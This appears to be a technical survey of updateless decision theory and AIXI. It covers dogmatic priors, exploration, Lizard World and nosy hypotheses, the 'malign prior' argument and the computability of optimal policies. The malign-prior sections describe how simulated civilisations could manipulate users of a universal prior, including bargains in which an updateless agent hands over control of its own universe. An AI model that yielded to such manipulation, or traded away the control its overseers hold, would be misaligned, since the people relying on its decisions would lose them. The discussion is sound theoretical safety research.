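Seven bits is a small difference between two reference machines. Two nearly identical programs would usually gain or lose the same number of bits on a new machine, but the heads program has to include a predictor that works out what the agent would do after tails, and the number of bits this takes depends on the machine. The tails program needs only someone who asks for money.

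Nothing the agent sees after the toss can reverse its choice, because both weights stay fixed. The agent can still learn from evidence that appears in both worlds before the toss. Suppose the prior gives weight 0.99 to a program that makes tails 128 times as likely as heads on every toss, and 0.01 to a program with a fair coin. Before Omega's toss, the agent sees ten others, five of them heads. The fair program gives that exact record a probability of about 1/1,000, and the biased program gives it about 3 in 100 billion. The fair program therefore almost entirely determines which policy is best after that record. The best policy is to pay, provided that on heads Omega asks what the agent would have done after the same record.

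The agent learns here for the same reason as in Dai's urn example, because each program affects the choice only to the extent that it makes the record likely. But a world can also respond to what the policy prescribes after a history that never occurs in that world. The world's weight in the comparison then does not depend on how well it predicts that history, so evidence cannot reduce that weight.

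### Exploration and its price

Designers of updating agents can partly compensate for a poor prior by making the agent try actions that look bad under that prior. An agent that simply maximises expected reward explores too little. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents Orseau's proof that this happens under any prior that covers all computable environments. In the proof, the agent can take a safe reward of 1/2 at every step or give it up for a while to explore. Exploring yields nothing, so the agent eventually stops for good. But another environment could behave identically up to that point and afterwards give explorers a reward of 1 at every step. The agent would never discover this, and would miss out on an extra 1/2 per step forever.

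Under a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy $\pi$, the agent may never explore. In the previous section's example, the environment that punishes departures from $\pi$ had 100 times the weight of the original mixture. An agent that uses Thompson sampling would still explore eventually. It draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Each draw has a 1/101 chance of coming from the part of the prior without the punishment, so this takes about 100 draws on average. If the agent then departs from $\pi$ and receives any reward above zero, it has refuted the punishing environment.

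*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the value Thompson sampling achieves and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of a countable class. Meulemans and colleagues recommend Thompson sampling to guard against bad universal priors.

BayesExp calculates how much information it can expect to gain by exploring, and explores whenever that amount exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. In the example, the expected gain from testing whether the punishment is real is about 0.08 bits, so BayesExp runs the test no later than when its threshold drops below that.

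An optimistic agent acts as if the most rewarding environment it has not ruled out were the true one, so the prior weight of the punishing environment does not deter it. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that such agents approach the best value in finite and compact classes of environments, a narrower result than the one for Thompson sampling.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when nothing dangerous is involved. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with slot machines in which arm 1 always pays slightly less than 1, one of $n$ other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If there are 100 other arms, arm 1 pays 0.99, and the agent has 100 pulls, an agent that always pulls arm 1 ends up 1 short of the maximum, while Thompson sampling loses about 50 while searching for the best arm.

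In a dangerous environment, exploring can destroy the agent. If each of 500 experiments carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents whose value converges to the best possible value in every computable environment. They assume that in the true environment no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever. Such an agent can never be sure that nothing better exists, so it has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they count as a serious loss of ability.

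An agent that maximises ex ante value explores no more than is optimal under its prior, because it has already counted the value of information. In the dogmatic example, following $\pi$ was worth 0.3 and departing from it was worth at most 0.0089. The second figure includes everything the agent would gain by discovering that there is no punishment. If the agent departs at the first step with probability $p$, it loses at least $0.291\,p$ in ex ante value. AIXI rejects further exploration for the same reason, so the agents that escape a dogmatic prior are those whose designers made them act against it.

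Designers could also force an updateless agent to explore, but this does not always free it. Suppose they override one of its actions and a good reward follows. A world that punishes actions cannot have produced that reward, so it no longer affects what the agent does next. But if the punishing world checks the whole policy, as in the previous section's variant, it also checks what the agent would do after an override that led to a good reward. The agent therefore goes back to following $\pi$ after the override, because this still protects its reward in the punishing world.

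### Snarks

Kosoy described another such world when examining the updateless intelligence metric, which scores an agent's code. There, creatures called Snarks produce a huge amount of utility whenever they see a robot whose machine code is all zeros. They eat any other robot and produce a huge amount of negative utility.

Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the all-zeros code earns 1 in the Snark universe, and every other code earns 0 there. Suppose also that the best other code earns 0.2 more than the all-zeros code on average elsewhere. If the Snark universe has weight $s$, the all-zeros code scores highest when

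$$s > 0.2\,(1-s),$$

which means whenever $s$ is above 1/6. Some reference machines give the Snark universe that much weight. The metric would then rate a program that does nothing as the most intelligent of all.

AIXI does not face this problem, because its environments receive only its actions. A robot is a physical object, so its code can have effects that do not pass through its actions. It also has limited computing power, so code that is ideal for one universe may be unable to model any other. A robot with the all-zeros code could live for years without meeting a Snark and learn nothing from that.

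The metric uses two Solomonoff measures, one for the physical world and one for the idealised machine. Kosoy considered the first harmless, since it can be treated as part of what the agent values. Kosoy blamed the second, which determines where in the physical world the agent appears, and proposed fixing this by having a separate machine observe the world before writing the agent's code.

### Lizard worlds

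In Demski's example, which does not depend on the physical effects of code, the prior gives some weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They richly reward an agent if its policy, including what it would do on Earth, matches that of an updating agent. An updateless agent may then refuse Omega in order to earn the lizards' reward, even if everything it has seen shows that it is on Earth.

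No-mega, who pays agents that would have refused Omega, is a small case of the same problem, which gets worse as the reward grows. If refusing earns $R$ dollars in Lizard World and paying is worth 4,950 dollars on Earth, the agent refuses whenever the weight of Lizard World relative to Earth exceeds $4{,}950/R$. The program for Lizard World can be seven bits longer than the one for Earth and still determine what the agent does if the reward is a million dollars, and 17 bits longer if it is a billion. If utility has no upper limit, the lower weight of longer programs may not protect the agent at all, because a short program can specify an enormous reward.

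Dai doubted that this problem is special to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and would then avoid apples for life. Dai suggested that reasonable priors would give such gods little weight. On this view, finding out which priors are reasonable is a task for philosophy, and the agent need not do it by learning.

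Demski accepted the comparison but thought the problem is worse for updateless agents. The apple hypothesis has to fit an updating agent's observations, so its program must predict life on Earth as well as the ordinary hypothesis does and then add an afterlife. Lizard World does not have to predict anything about Earth. If the lizards reward updating in every world, their program need not even pick out Earth, and it could be shorter than Earth's own. Designers can also correct an updating agent's estimates with feedback, but feedback doesn't lower a hypothesis's prior weight. Demski noted that bounded utility would limit the problem, because a reward for behaviour in many worlds leaves less for behaviour on Earth.

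A better prior would solve the problem, as Dai says, but using a universal prior does not guarantee a better one, because Lizard World has a short program on some reference machines.

Another reply is that opposite hypotheses may cancel. For every world that rewards updating, there may be another that punishes it, and the agent is misled only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski conceded overstating how often lizard worlds would take over, but did not expect everything to cancel. If one hypothesis is even one bit longer than its opposite, it gets half the weight, so half of the larger weight is left uncancelled. Suppose the worlds that give the agent a million dollars for refusing to pay Omega have a total weight of 0.02, and those that give it the same amount for paying have 0.01. Refusing then gains a net 10,000 dollars in ex ante value from these worlds, while paying gains only about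 4,800 from the remaining ones. The indifference prior produces exact cancellation only by making every policy equally good.

### Whether the agent should keep paying

Some defenders of updateless choice accept its consequences even when they look wasteful. Demski tests this view with a version of the mugging in which Omega returns every week but the coin is flipped only once. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for 100 dollars each week. If it landed heads, Omega pays 10,000 dollars each week that it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. Before the flip, each week is worth an expected 4,950 dollars, ignoring discounting, so an updateless agent never stops paying. If the coin landed tails, the agent has given away about 52,000 dollars after ten years.

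Demski expects many people in the repeated mugging to decide at some point that they are wasting money on a world that never existed, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Dai thinks an updateless agent handles this case correctly. Defenders of updatelessness argue that such an agent sacrifices something in one branch only when it has a good reason in another, and that an agent that eventually updates would ignore that reason. In their view, learning is just reacting to new information as one's earlier self would have wanted.

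Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is a good reason only if the prior deserves trust. This reply is stronger against Lizard World, where no one stipulates that the prior gives that world the right weight, than against the repeated mugging. The coin in the mugging is fair by stipulation, so anyone who agrees to pay the first time has little reason to refuse the hundredth.

### Nosy neighbours

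The same problem can affect an agent that has to learn what is valuable. In another of Demski's examples, the agent gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses: that puppies are valuable, and that rainbows are. It will find out which is true before it acts. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are, because puppies are harder to make.

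If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the universe where it is true, the best policy is to make whatever turns out to be valuable. Demski calls a hypothesis a nosy neighbour if it also assigns value to what happens in universes where it is false. The table compares the policies when neither hypothesis is a nosy neighbour and when both give equal weight to the two universes.

| Policy | Neither hypothesis is nosy | Both are nosy |
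|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the updateless agent always makes rainbows, even after finding out that only puppies are valuable. The rainbow hypothesis alone is enough to cause this, because making rainbows everywhere is worth 100 whether or not the puppy hypothesis is nosy. But if the rainbow hypothesis values rainbows in the other universe at a fraction $n$ of their value in its own, making rainbows everywhere is worth $50(1+n)$, which exceeds 95 only when $n$ is above 0.9. The threshold falls as the stakes become more unequal. If rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.09.

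Nosy hypotheses are hard to keep out of a broad prior. A utility function can depend on the results of arbitrary computations, and some computations in the rainbow universe model the puppy universe well. The rainbow hypothesis can therefore assign value to what the agent does in the puppy universe, even if its utility function depends only on what happens in the rainbow universe.

Nosy values are not obviously irrational either. *Geometric UDT*, a later essay by Demski, observes that people want their values satisfied even in universes where they would have had different ones. An agent without nosy values would not care if everyone around it were being tortured, so "nice neighbors", a name suggested for non-nosy hypotheses in the discussion of the essay, fits badly. A rule against nosy hypotheses would therefore also exclude much ordinary moral concern.

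Still, the essay calls filling the universe with rainbows an avoidable catastrophe if people in fact love puppies. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski proposes choosing the policy that maximises the product, rather than the average, of the hypotheses' gains over what an updating policy would give them.

### Wyeth's objection to consistency

Arguments for updateless choice usually appeal to consistency. An agent that updates may do things its earlier self would have paid to prevent, which an agent that keeps to its ex ante policy never does. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that consistency is a good standard for beliefs but breaks down when pushed this far.

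Wyeth accepts that consistent degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, since otherwise an agent would accept sets of bets that are certain to lose. But unless a prior captures something about reality, it consists of mistaken beliefs, and an agent that acts on them may never discover the mistake. Wyeth expects reasonable priors to come to agree in practice as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent loses this protection because it never revises its prior.

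A poor prior is more dangerous the further back the agent places its standpoint. On the strictest view, the agent should keep every commitment it would have made before it existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point it would know only what pure reason can establish about the universe. Wyeth finds it unclear which priors would be safe to use so early without near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

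Dai's version also holds the agent to its earlier beliefs about mathematics, so an agent could follow a bad strategy forever because of a mathematical error it has long since corrected.

A defender might reply that every mathematically possible world exists, so an agent that does best across all of them does best in reality. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in these worlds, doubts that practical agents could reason about them even if they exist, and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete the others here. Wyeth would rather have an agent choose its commitments by evidential decision theory, using everything it knows at the time, but concedes that this agent could have similar problems if it were free to rewrite itself when first created, when it still knows almost nothing.

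*Coherent Care* argues that updateless and updating theories can't be reconciled by saying that the first are about which policy is best and the second about which action is best now. An agent that has just seen tails can do only one thing, so it needs to know which answer to act on. The paper mentions Wyeth's distinction between theories of action and theories of policy as a view similar to the one it rejects.

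Defenders of updatelessness can also reply that updating is unstable, because an updating agent that expects to meet predictors and can rewrite itself has a reason to make itself updateless. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would leave its own method unchanged. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

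These results need assumptions, and one critic of the general idea doubts that a central one holds in practice. When people decide how to program a machine, their decision may correlate mainly with other people's decisions, while the machine's decision a thousand years later may correlate mainly with those of other machines. The programmers might then not want the machine to choose by its own correlations. Even if the assumption held, stability would not answer Wyeth's objection, because an agent judges its method by its own prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior would also choose to keep its method, since it would be almost certain that any change leading it away from $\pi$ would make it lose all future reward.

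## Worlds whose inhabitants try to influence users of the prior

Demski stipulated that the inhabitants of Lizard World reward updating, and a sceptic can ask why such a world should have noticeable weight. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect worlds with meddling inhabitants in any universal prior. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. If the inhabitants work out that someone elsewhere makes decisions with a universal prior, they may try to steer those decisions by influencing the output of the program that simulates them. Christiano therefore called the prior "malign".

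Suppose people use the prior to predict the data from a camera, and base an important decision on the predictions. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and outputs what the camera records. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write the camera's data wherever they expect the program simulating them to read its output. Both programs fit the data equally well as long as the inhabitants copy accurately, but when the decision arrives, they write different data to influence it.

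### The premises

The argument depends on there being simple universes that contain reasoners. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) uses the Game of Life as its example. Xu estimates that the rules take about 6 bytes in a suitable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life about 8, and a rule for reading the output about 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes describe an eight-by-eight block of cells, and the claim that such a small pattern can lead to life is a guess. The universal prior does not penalise long running times, so the inhabitants have as long as they need to evolve, spread and study other universes.

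The inhabitants must also control the output. The program's reading rule might report the state of one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants cannot see the rule, but they can rank candidate rules by simplicity and write their message in many places at once. Some of the simplest rules start reading before anyone has evolved, so the inhabitants cannot control what those rules output. Christiano replies that a camera on Earth is not a simple place to read from either, so this handicap applies to the direct program too.

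Finally, the inhabitants must want to influence other universes enough to spend resources on it. Christiano thinks a slight interest is enough. He notes in the discussion under Michael Cohen's critique, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, that a civilisation with only a 1 per cent chance of making the attempt loses just 7 bits of weight.

Rival civilisations might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the simplest one may dominate on a given reference machine, and that a hundred equally strong ones could each act with 1 per cent probability or form a coalition.

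### Counting the bits

Adding a second universe could make a program shorter. Xu compares this to an awkward programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs in that language is to quote an ordinary program and call an interpreter on it.

The argument reduces to a comparison of lengths. Let $d$ be the length of the direct program, which specifies our physics, the starting conditions and the camera. The roundabout program needs $a$ bits for the other universe, $o$ bits for a reading rule that its inhabitants control, and $t$ bits for the chance that they try at all. They must also choose which record to imitate. Suppose they choose at random, in proportion to each record's weight under the prior they want to influence, but consider only records that feed into important decisions. If those records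 have a fraction $2^{-s}$ of the total weight, picking out ours costs $d-s$ bits. The roundabout program then outweighs the direct one when

$$a + o + t + (d - s) < d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a + o + t < s.$$

The saving $s$ corresponds to what participants in the debate call the anthropic update. The direct program has to single out the camera from everything that could be recorded, while the inhabitants start by assuming that someone is using the record to make a decision.

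Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits the inhabitants, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. These figures give a saving of 30 to 40 bits, well short of the 128 bits for a Game of Life universe, but they leave out how rarely anyone uses the prior. Xu separately estimates that fully describing the situation, including the use of the prior and the choice of machine, takes at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits. A saving that large would easily make the roundabout program the shorter one, but $s$ cannot exceed $d$, so it is possible only if the direct program is itself at least a megabyte long. If a few thousand bits are enough to specify our universe and find a camera in it, the saving is at most that many bits.

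Christiano's estimate of the other side of the inequality favours the roundabout program more. Among programs that do anything interesting, he gives these civilisations a weight above one in a million or one in a billion, which puts $a + o + t$ at 20 to 30 bits. Even Xu's smaller saving would then put the roundabout program level with the direct one or ahead of it, so the conclusion depends on rough guesses.

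### Wyeth's change of mind

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) withdraws Wyeth's two earlier objections to the argument. The first was that reasoning with the universal prior is correct, so if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, its users should believe that too, and nobody is attacking them. The second was that the simulators' program saves no length over the direct one, because both have to point to our planet.

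Solomonoff's prior does not assume that it is running on a computer. Before any data arrive, it assigns some probability to their being a record from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A reasoner that knew it was part of the universe would look for the source of its data only where something could be doing the reasoning. The direct program needs extra bits to encode this restriction, while the simulators' program needs almost none because the simulators care only about decision-makers. The prior may therefore favour the simulation because it lacks information that its users have, and in that case they have no reason to adopt the probability it assigns to the simulation.

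The comparison is then between the number of bits needed to describe the simulators' universe and the number needed to locate a decision-maker in ours, and Wyeth cannot say which is larger. Wei Dai had argued that the simulators could win by running many copies. If their universe has our laws of physics but different starting conditions, a program that points to one of their reconstructions of Earth need not be much longer than one that points to the real Earth, and they might build a trillion reconstructions. Wyeth replies that the copies don't multiply the simulators' weight by a trillion, because singling out one copy takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the gain, as with Nesov's 1,000 copies.

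The program must also determine when the simulators intervene. Only about two million moments have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so moments with short descriptions become rare as time passes. Wyeth concludes that a user of the prior should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind, though this might take many years. Dai expects the simulators to counter this by abandoning each simulation after intervening and starting another from the unaltered history.

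The argument depends on several conditions that may not hold. The simulators' universe has to produce intelligence without a program that builds it in, since such a program could use the same code to find the decision-maker directly. Intelligence also has to appear early, because a very late date may take many bits to specify. The universe's inhabitants need to care about other universes, have enough computing power and coordinate with rivals. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

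In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the weakness extends beyond Solomonoff's prior. Any reasoner that prefers simple explanations and describes the world only through its own inputs needs "bridge rules" to connect those inputs to physics, and simulators can make these rules simpler. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise thinks that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), one of the few research papers to discuss the worry, calls it "anthropic capture" and applies it to AI models that predict text. If a model learns a very general search over explanations of its data, those explanations will include the simulation hypothesis.

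### What the inhabitants can know

The strongest objection to the argument comes from nostalgebraist's blog post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). A civilisation inside a computable universe can influence the universal prior, but the prior is uncomputable, so the civilisation cannot simulate anyone who uses it exactly and therefore cannot predict them. It can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such approximations favour fast programs. A program that simulates the evolution of life is extremely slow, so the civilisation cannot influence those users.

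A further difficulty arises if the approximation does run the civilisation's program, because the civilisation is then simulating a world that is simulating it. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time the civilisation simulates the moment when someone reads its output, that moment is in its own distant past.

One reply is that manipulation does not require an exact simulation. One of a government's ten expert advisers can guess how officials will judge the advice without building a copy of the government. Another reply uses reflective oracles, which give consistent probabilities for the behaviour of programs that consult the oracle. A sceptic objects that if the civilisation reacts to the oracle's answers, those answers may turn into noise, as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors does. A defender answers that narrowing $2^{100}$ possible actions to two would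 still convey 99 bits. Nobody in the exchange has a formal model that would settle this, but nostalgebraist has shown that the usual account of simulating the prior's users leaves out a necessary step.

Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could find the output channel. The example in the exchange under Cohen's critique is a Turing machine with 80 instructions for its output tape, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the inhabitants can't tell from inside the simulated universe which rule applies. Christiano replies that they can ignore the many rules that produce only garbage and put the same message into several candidate channels, such as the most energetic events in their universe. They need only make their message more likely to be read than a camera built without the output in mind. This seems right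 as a comparison with the camera, but the size of $o$ is still unknown.

Another reviewer of Xu's essay, John Wentworth, points out that Solomonoff's guarantees for prediction limit the damage, since reasoners who keep distorting their predictions lose their weight. He thinks the problem arises when those guarantees fail because the data depend on the predictor's own output. Christiano answers that the reasoners can wait for a decision on which nobody will get feedback in time. Limiting the total number of mistakes does not help if the one they cause is irreversible.

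### What changes for an updateless agent

An updateless agent with the same mixture as AIXI obeys simulators whenever AIXI would, even though it never conditions on its data and so has no posterior for them to take over. This is because the simulators' programs are ordinary environments in that mixture. AIXI's rewards arrive in its percepts, so a simulator that controls the percepts can reward obedience as much as it likes.

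An agent is better protected if it cares about what happens in the world rather than about its inputs. In a comment on Xu's essay, Christiano suggests that judging policies by their consequences should be safe, because malign worlds dominate the explanation of the agent's experiences without dominating what it values. Kosoy replies that this is "sort of true" of updateless decision theory. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which aliens turn real planets into "zoo" Earths and control what the inhabitants observe. Suppose there are 1,000 zoo Earths for every natural one, and the agent's choice affects half of all value on a natural Earth but only a millionth on a zoo Earth. The zoo Earths together then count for 0.001, against 0.5 for the natural one, so the agent should act as if it were on the natural Earth.

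A commenter there adds that this requires only the right utility function, with no special rule for weighting Earths. But if the agent must learn that function by observing a person, the aliens can corrupt the observations it learns from. The calculation also doesn't depend on updatelessness, since an updating agent with the same values would compare the same two numbers.

The two kinds of agent differ when the simulators can reason about the agent's policy. In Christiano's argument, a malign program must reproduce the agent's data. Simulators who reward a policy for what it prescribes on the real Earth do not have to do this, and neither did Demski's lizards. If the agent already values what happens in the simulators' universe, the simulators do not need an output channel either. Cohen's objection and most of the bit-counting then no longer apply, and the only remaining comparison is between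 the lengths of the two universes' descriptions. No one in the debate spells out this version, but it follows from combining Christiano's story with Demski's point about Lizard World.

Suppose the agent controls half the value in its own universe, and the simulators offer to devote a thousandth of theirs to what it values if its policy hands over that control. If utility in each universe runs from 0 to 1 and the simulators' universe has a description $b$ bits shorter, the agent accepts when

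$$2^{b} \times 0.001 > 0.5,$$

which means that nine bits are enough. An updating agent that has learned it is on the real Earth turns the offer down.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the prior means. If its weights express how much the agent cares about each universe, one interpretation Dai considered, the agent has made a good trade. If they express beliefs, and the prior overrates slightly simpler universes, the agent has given up its own universe for very little. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly describes the malign prior as one that leads to bad trades with agents in other universes, and argues that any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude exposes the agent to such trades.

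For threats, as opposed to offers, another commenter in the same discussion proposes refusing whatever the simulators demand, arguing that they will bother to simulate only an agent that would give in. An opponent objects that malign hypotheses look to the agent like ordinary beliefs about what its actions will lead to, so it cannot single them out and ignore them. Refusal suits an updateless agent better than an updating one, because the updateless agent compares policies before any threat arrives and can take into account the threats that a policy of refusal would prevent. But refusing leaves it worse off in worlds whose inhabitants carry out their threats regardless, and only the prior determines how much weight those worlds get.

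Nostalgebraist's objection applies here too. To reward a policy, the simulators must know what it prescribes, and no computable civilisation can work that out in general for an agent that uses the exact universal prior. The simulators could bargain only over choices they can predict by some shortcut, or with agents that approximate the prior.

There is little literature to settle any of this. LessWrong's page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten forum posts, and none of their titles mentions updateless choice. Most writing on the updateless case is in comments, without theorems or worked models. Xu's figure of 16 bytes is the closest thing to an estimate of how simple a bargaining universe could be, and half of those bytes depend on a guess about the smallest pattern that can give rise to life.

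## How uncomputable the best policy is

Nostalgebraist's objection relied on the universal prior being uncomputable. This also limits the agent, which has to find the policy with the highest ex ante value before following it. But algorithms can approximate some uncomputable quantities much better than others. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter work out how well they can approximate AIXI. Since AIXI's policy has the highest ex ante value under its mixture, their results also apply to an updateless agent whose environment responds only to its actions.

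### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts questions by how much an algorithm can find out about them. Computable questions are at the bottom, where an algorithm gives the answer and stops. If the answer is a real number, the algorithm gives it to any accuracy requested.

No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt. But an algorithm can run the program, answer "no" while it runs, and switch to "yes" if it halts. This method changes its answer at most once and always ends up right, although we never know whether a "no" is final. A quantity is limit computable if some algorithm produces estimates that converge to it, even if the algorithm never indicates how close they are. If the estimates never fall, the quantity is approachable from below, or lower semicomputable.

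Whether a program will print symbols forever is a harder question. Suppose a guessing algorithm always settled on the right answer. One could then write a program that runs this algorithm on the program's own code and prints a symbol whenever the current guess is "it will stop printing". This program prints forever if the guesses settle on "it will stop printing", and stops printing if they settle on "it will print forever". The final guess is wrong either way, so the question is not limit computable. Even with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about halting, the question would be as hard as the halting problem is without one.

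The table gives the main results. AIXI has separate rows for the recursive and iterative value functions, which treat rewards differently in histories that end early.

| Object | Position in the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | Approachable from below, not computable |
| Predictions from $M$ | Limit computable, not approachable from below |
| $M$ without the programs that stop printing | Not limit computable on some reference machines |
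| AIXI, recursive value | Not computable on any machine, at most one level above limit computable |
| AIXI to within $\varepsilon$, recursive value | Limit computable, not computable on some machines |
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite lifetime | Not limit computable on some machines, even to within $\varepsilon$ |

### The Solomonoff prior

One can approach $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. On the toy machine from the first section, the estimate of $M(11)$ might start at 0, rise to 1/2 when the program 0 has printed 11, and reach 5/8 when the program 110 has too. One can tell that this estimate is complete because the toy machine has only three programs, but on a universal machine, some program that is still running might yet print $x$.

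If $M$ were computable, a program could generate the sequence in which every bit is the one with the lower probability under $M$. Each bit would at least halve the probability, so the first $t$ bits would have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But if this program is 1,000 bits long, $M$ assigns every prefix of its output a probability of at least $2^{-1{,}000}$. These bounds contradict each other at $t = 1{,}001$.

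A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise. After 11, the toy machine predicts another 1 with probability $M(111)/M(11) = 4/5$. An algorithm that has found only the program 0 estimates this probability at 1, then lowers the estimate when it finds 110. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a short proof by Sterkenburg that predictions cannot all be approximated from below. If they could, an algorithm could repeatedly search for a point where $M$ makes one bit more likely than the other and put the less likely bit there. This would produce a computable sequence that $M$ never learned to predict, which contradicts Solomonoff's guarantee.

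Solomonoff's rescaling makes the predictions add up to one and keeps them limit computable. Excluding the programs that stop printing would instead require knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that this version of the prior is harder to approximate.

### Ties between actions

AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction, using an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would and reward 1 forever after its first deviation. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. As AIXI followed its own policy there, its expected value would fall towards 0. Once it fell below $w$, deviating would have a higher expected value, at least $w$, so AIXI would deviate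 from its own policy, which is impossible.

AIXI may not even be limit computable, partly because actions can tie. An algorithm can approximate the value of each action, and if the values differ, the estimates eventually show which is higher. If the values are equal, which estimate is higher may keep changing forever. A rule such as "go left in a tie" does not help, because a finite calculation may never reveal the tie.

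*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise with an example, restated here in terms of printing. A signal names a program, and the agent then goes left or right. Going right gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The reward for going left depends on which of infinitely many environments the agent is in, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the $i$-th environment, going left gives the same reward as going right if the program ever prints an $i$-th symbol, and otherwise it ends the environment. Left and right therefore tie only if the program prints forever, so an agent that goes left in ties would have to know which programs print forever.

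This example is hard only because of its tie-breaking rule. Always going right is also a best policy and requires no calculation. The example is not a universal mixture, in which other environments would usually break the tie. With the recursive value function, Leike and Hutter's bounds leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable. The later journal article, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2018), gives matching upper and lower bounds in most cases, but not all.

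### Conditioning on surviving forever

The iterative value function adds a second obstacle, which Leike and Hutter use to prove that AIXI is not limit computable. Suppose again that a signal names a program. This time, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while a risky action gives a reward of 1 for each symbol the program prints, and the environment ends if the program stops printing. The iterative value function excludes rewards from histories that end, so the risky action has value 1 if the program prints forever and 0 if it does not.

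Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that gives this environment four times the weight of the original mixture. The better action's value is then higher by at least 1/8, whatever the rest of the mixture contributes. Any policy whose value stays within 1/9 of the optimum after every history must therefore answer correctly for every program, which no limit-computable policy can do.

The recursive value function removes this obstacle. Suppose the discount weights after the choice are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the program stops after three symbols. The risky action is then worth 7/8 instead of 0. Once the program has printed two symbols, an algorithm can establish that the action is worth at least 3/4, more than the 1/2 from the safe one. Because rewards are never negative, running programs longer and looking further ahead can only add to the total. With the iterative function, looking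 further ahead can also cancel rewards already counted, if a history turns out to end. A finite lifetime also avoids the problem, because histories then only have to last a fixed number of steps.

### Settling for nearly the best

The difficulty with ties disappears if the agent accepts a policy whose value is always within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. It can then keep its current choice until another action looks clearly better, so small fluctuations around a tie no longer make it switch. In the example with left and right, if the program stops after 20 symbols, going left loses only about a millionth of the value, so an agent with a larger margin doesn't need to find out whether it does.

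Leike and Hutter prove that, for the recursive value function with an infinite lifetime, on every reference machine some limit-computable policy has a value within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's. This margin can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

Such a policy may still not be computable. In another of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and a risky one gives 1 forever if a given program halts and 0 otherwise. With suitable weights, any policy within 1/9 of the best after every history solves the halting problem. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because without it theory could not guide practical approximations. The requirement is weak because it sets no limit on how long the approximation takes.

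### Tables that come close to the best score

An updateless agent chooses by ex ante value alone, so it does not need a policy that is nearly the best after every history. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors* that computable policies can come as close as we like to the ex ante value of any policy, including AIXI's. Take any policy $\pi$, copy its actions for the first $k$ steps into a table, and repeat one fixed action afterwards. As with any two policies that agree for $k$ steps, their values differ by at most the share of the discount weight that remains afterwards:

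$$\left|V^{\pi}_{\xi} - V^{\text{table}}_{\xi}\right| \le \frac{\gamma_{k+1}+\gamma_{k+2}+\cdots}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2+\cdots}.$$

A long enough table makes this share as small as we like. The table is still finite, so the new policy is computable even if $\pi$ is not.

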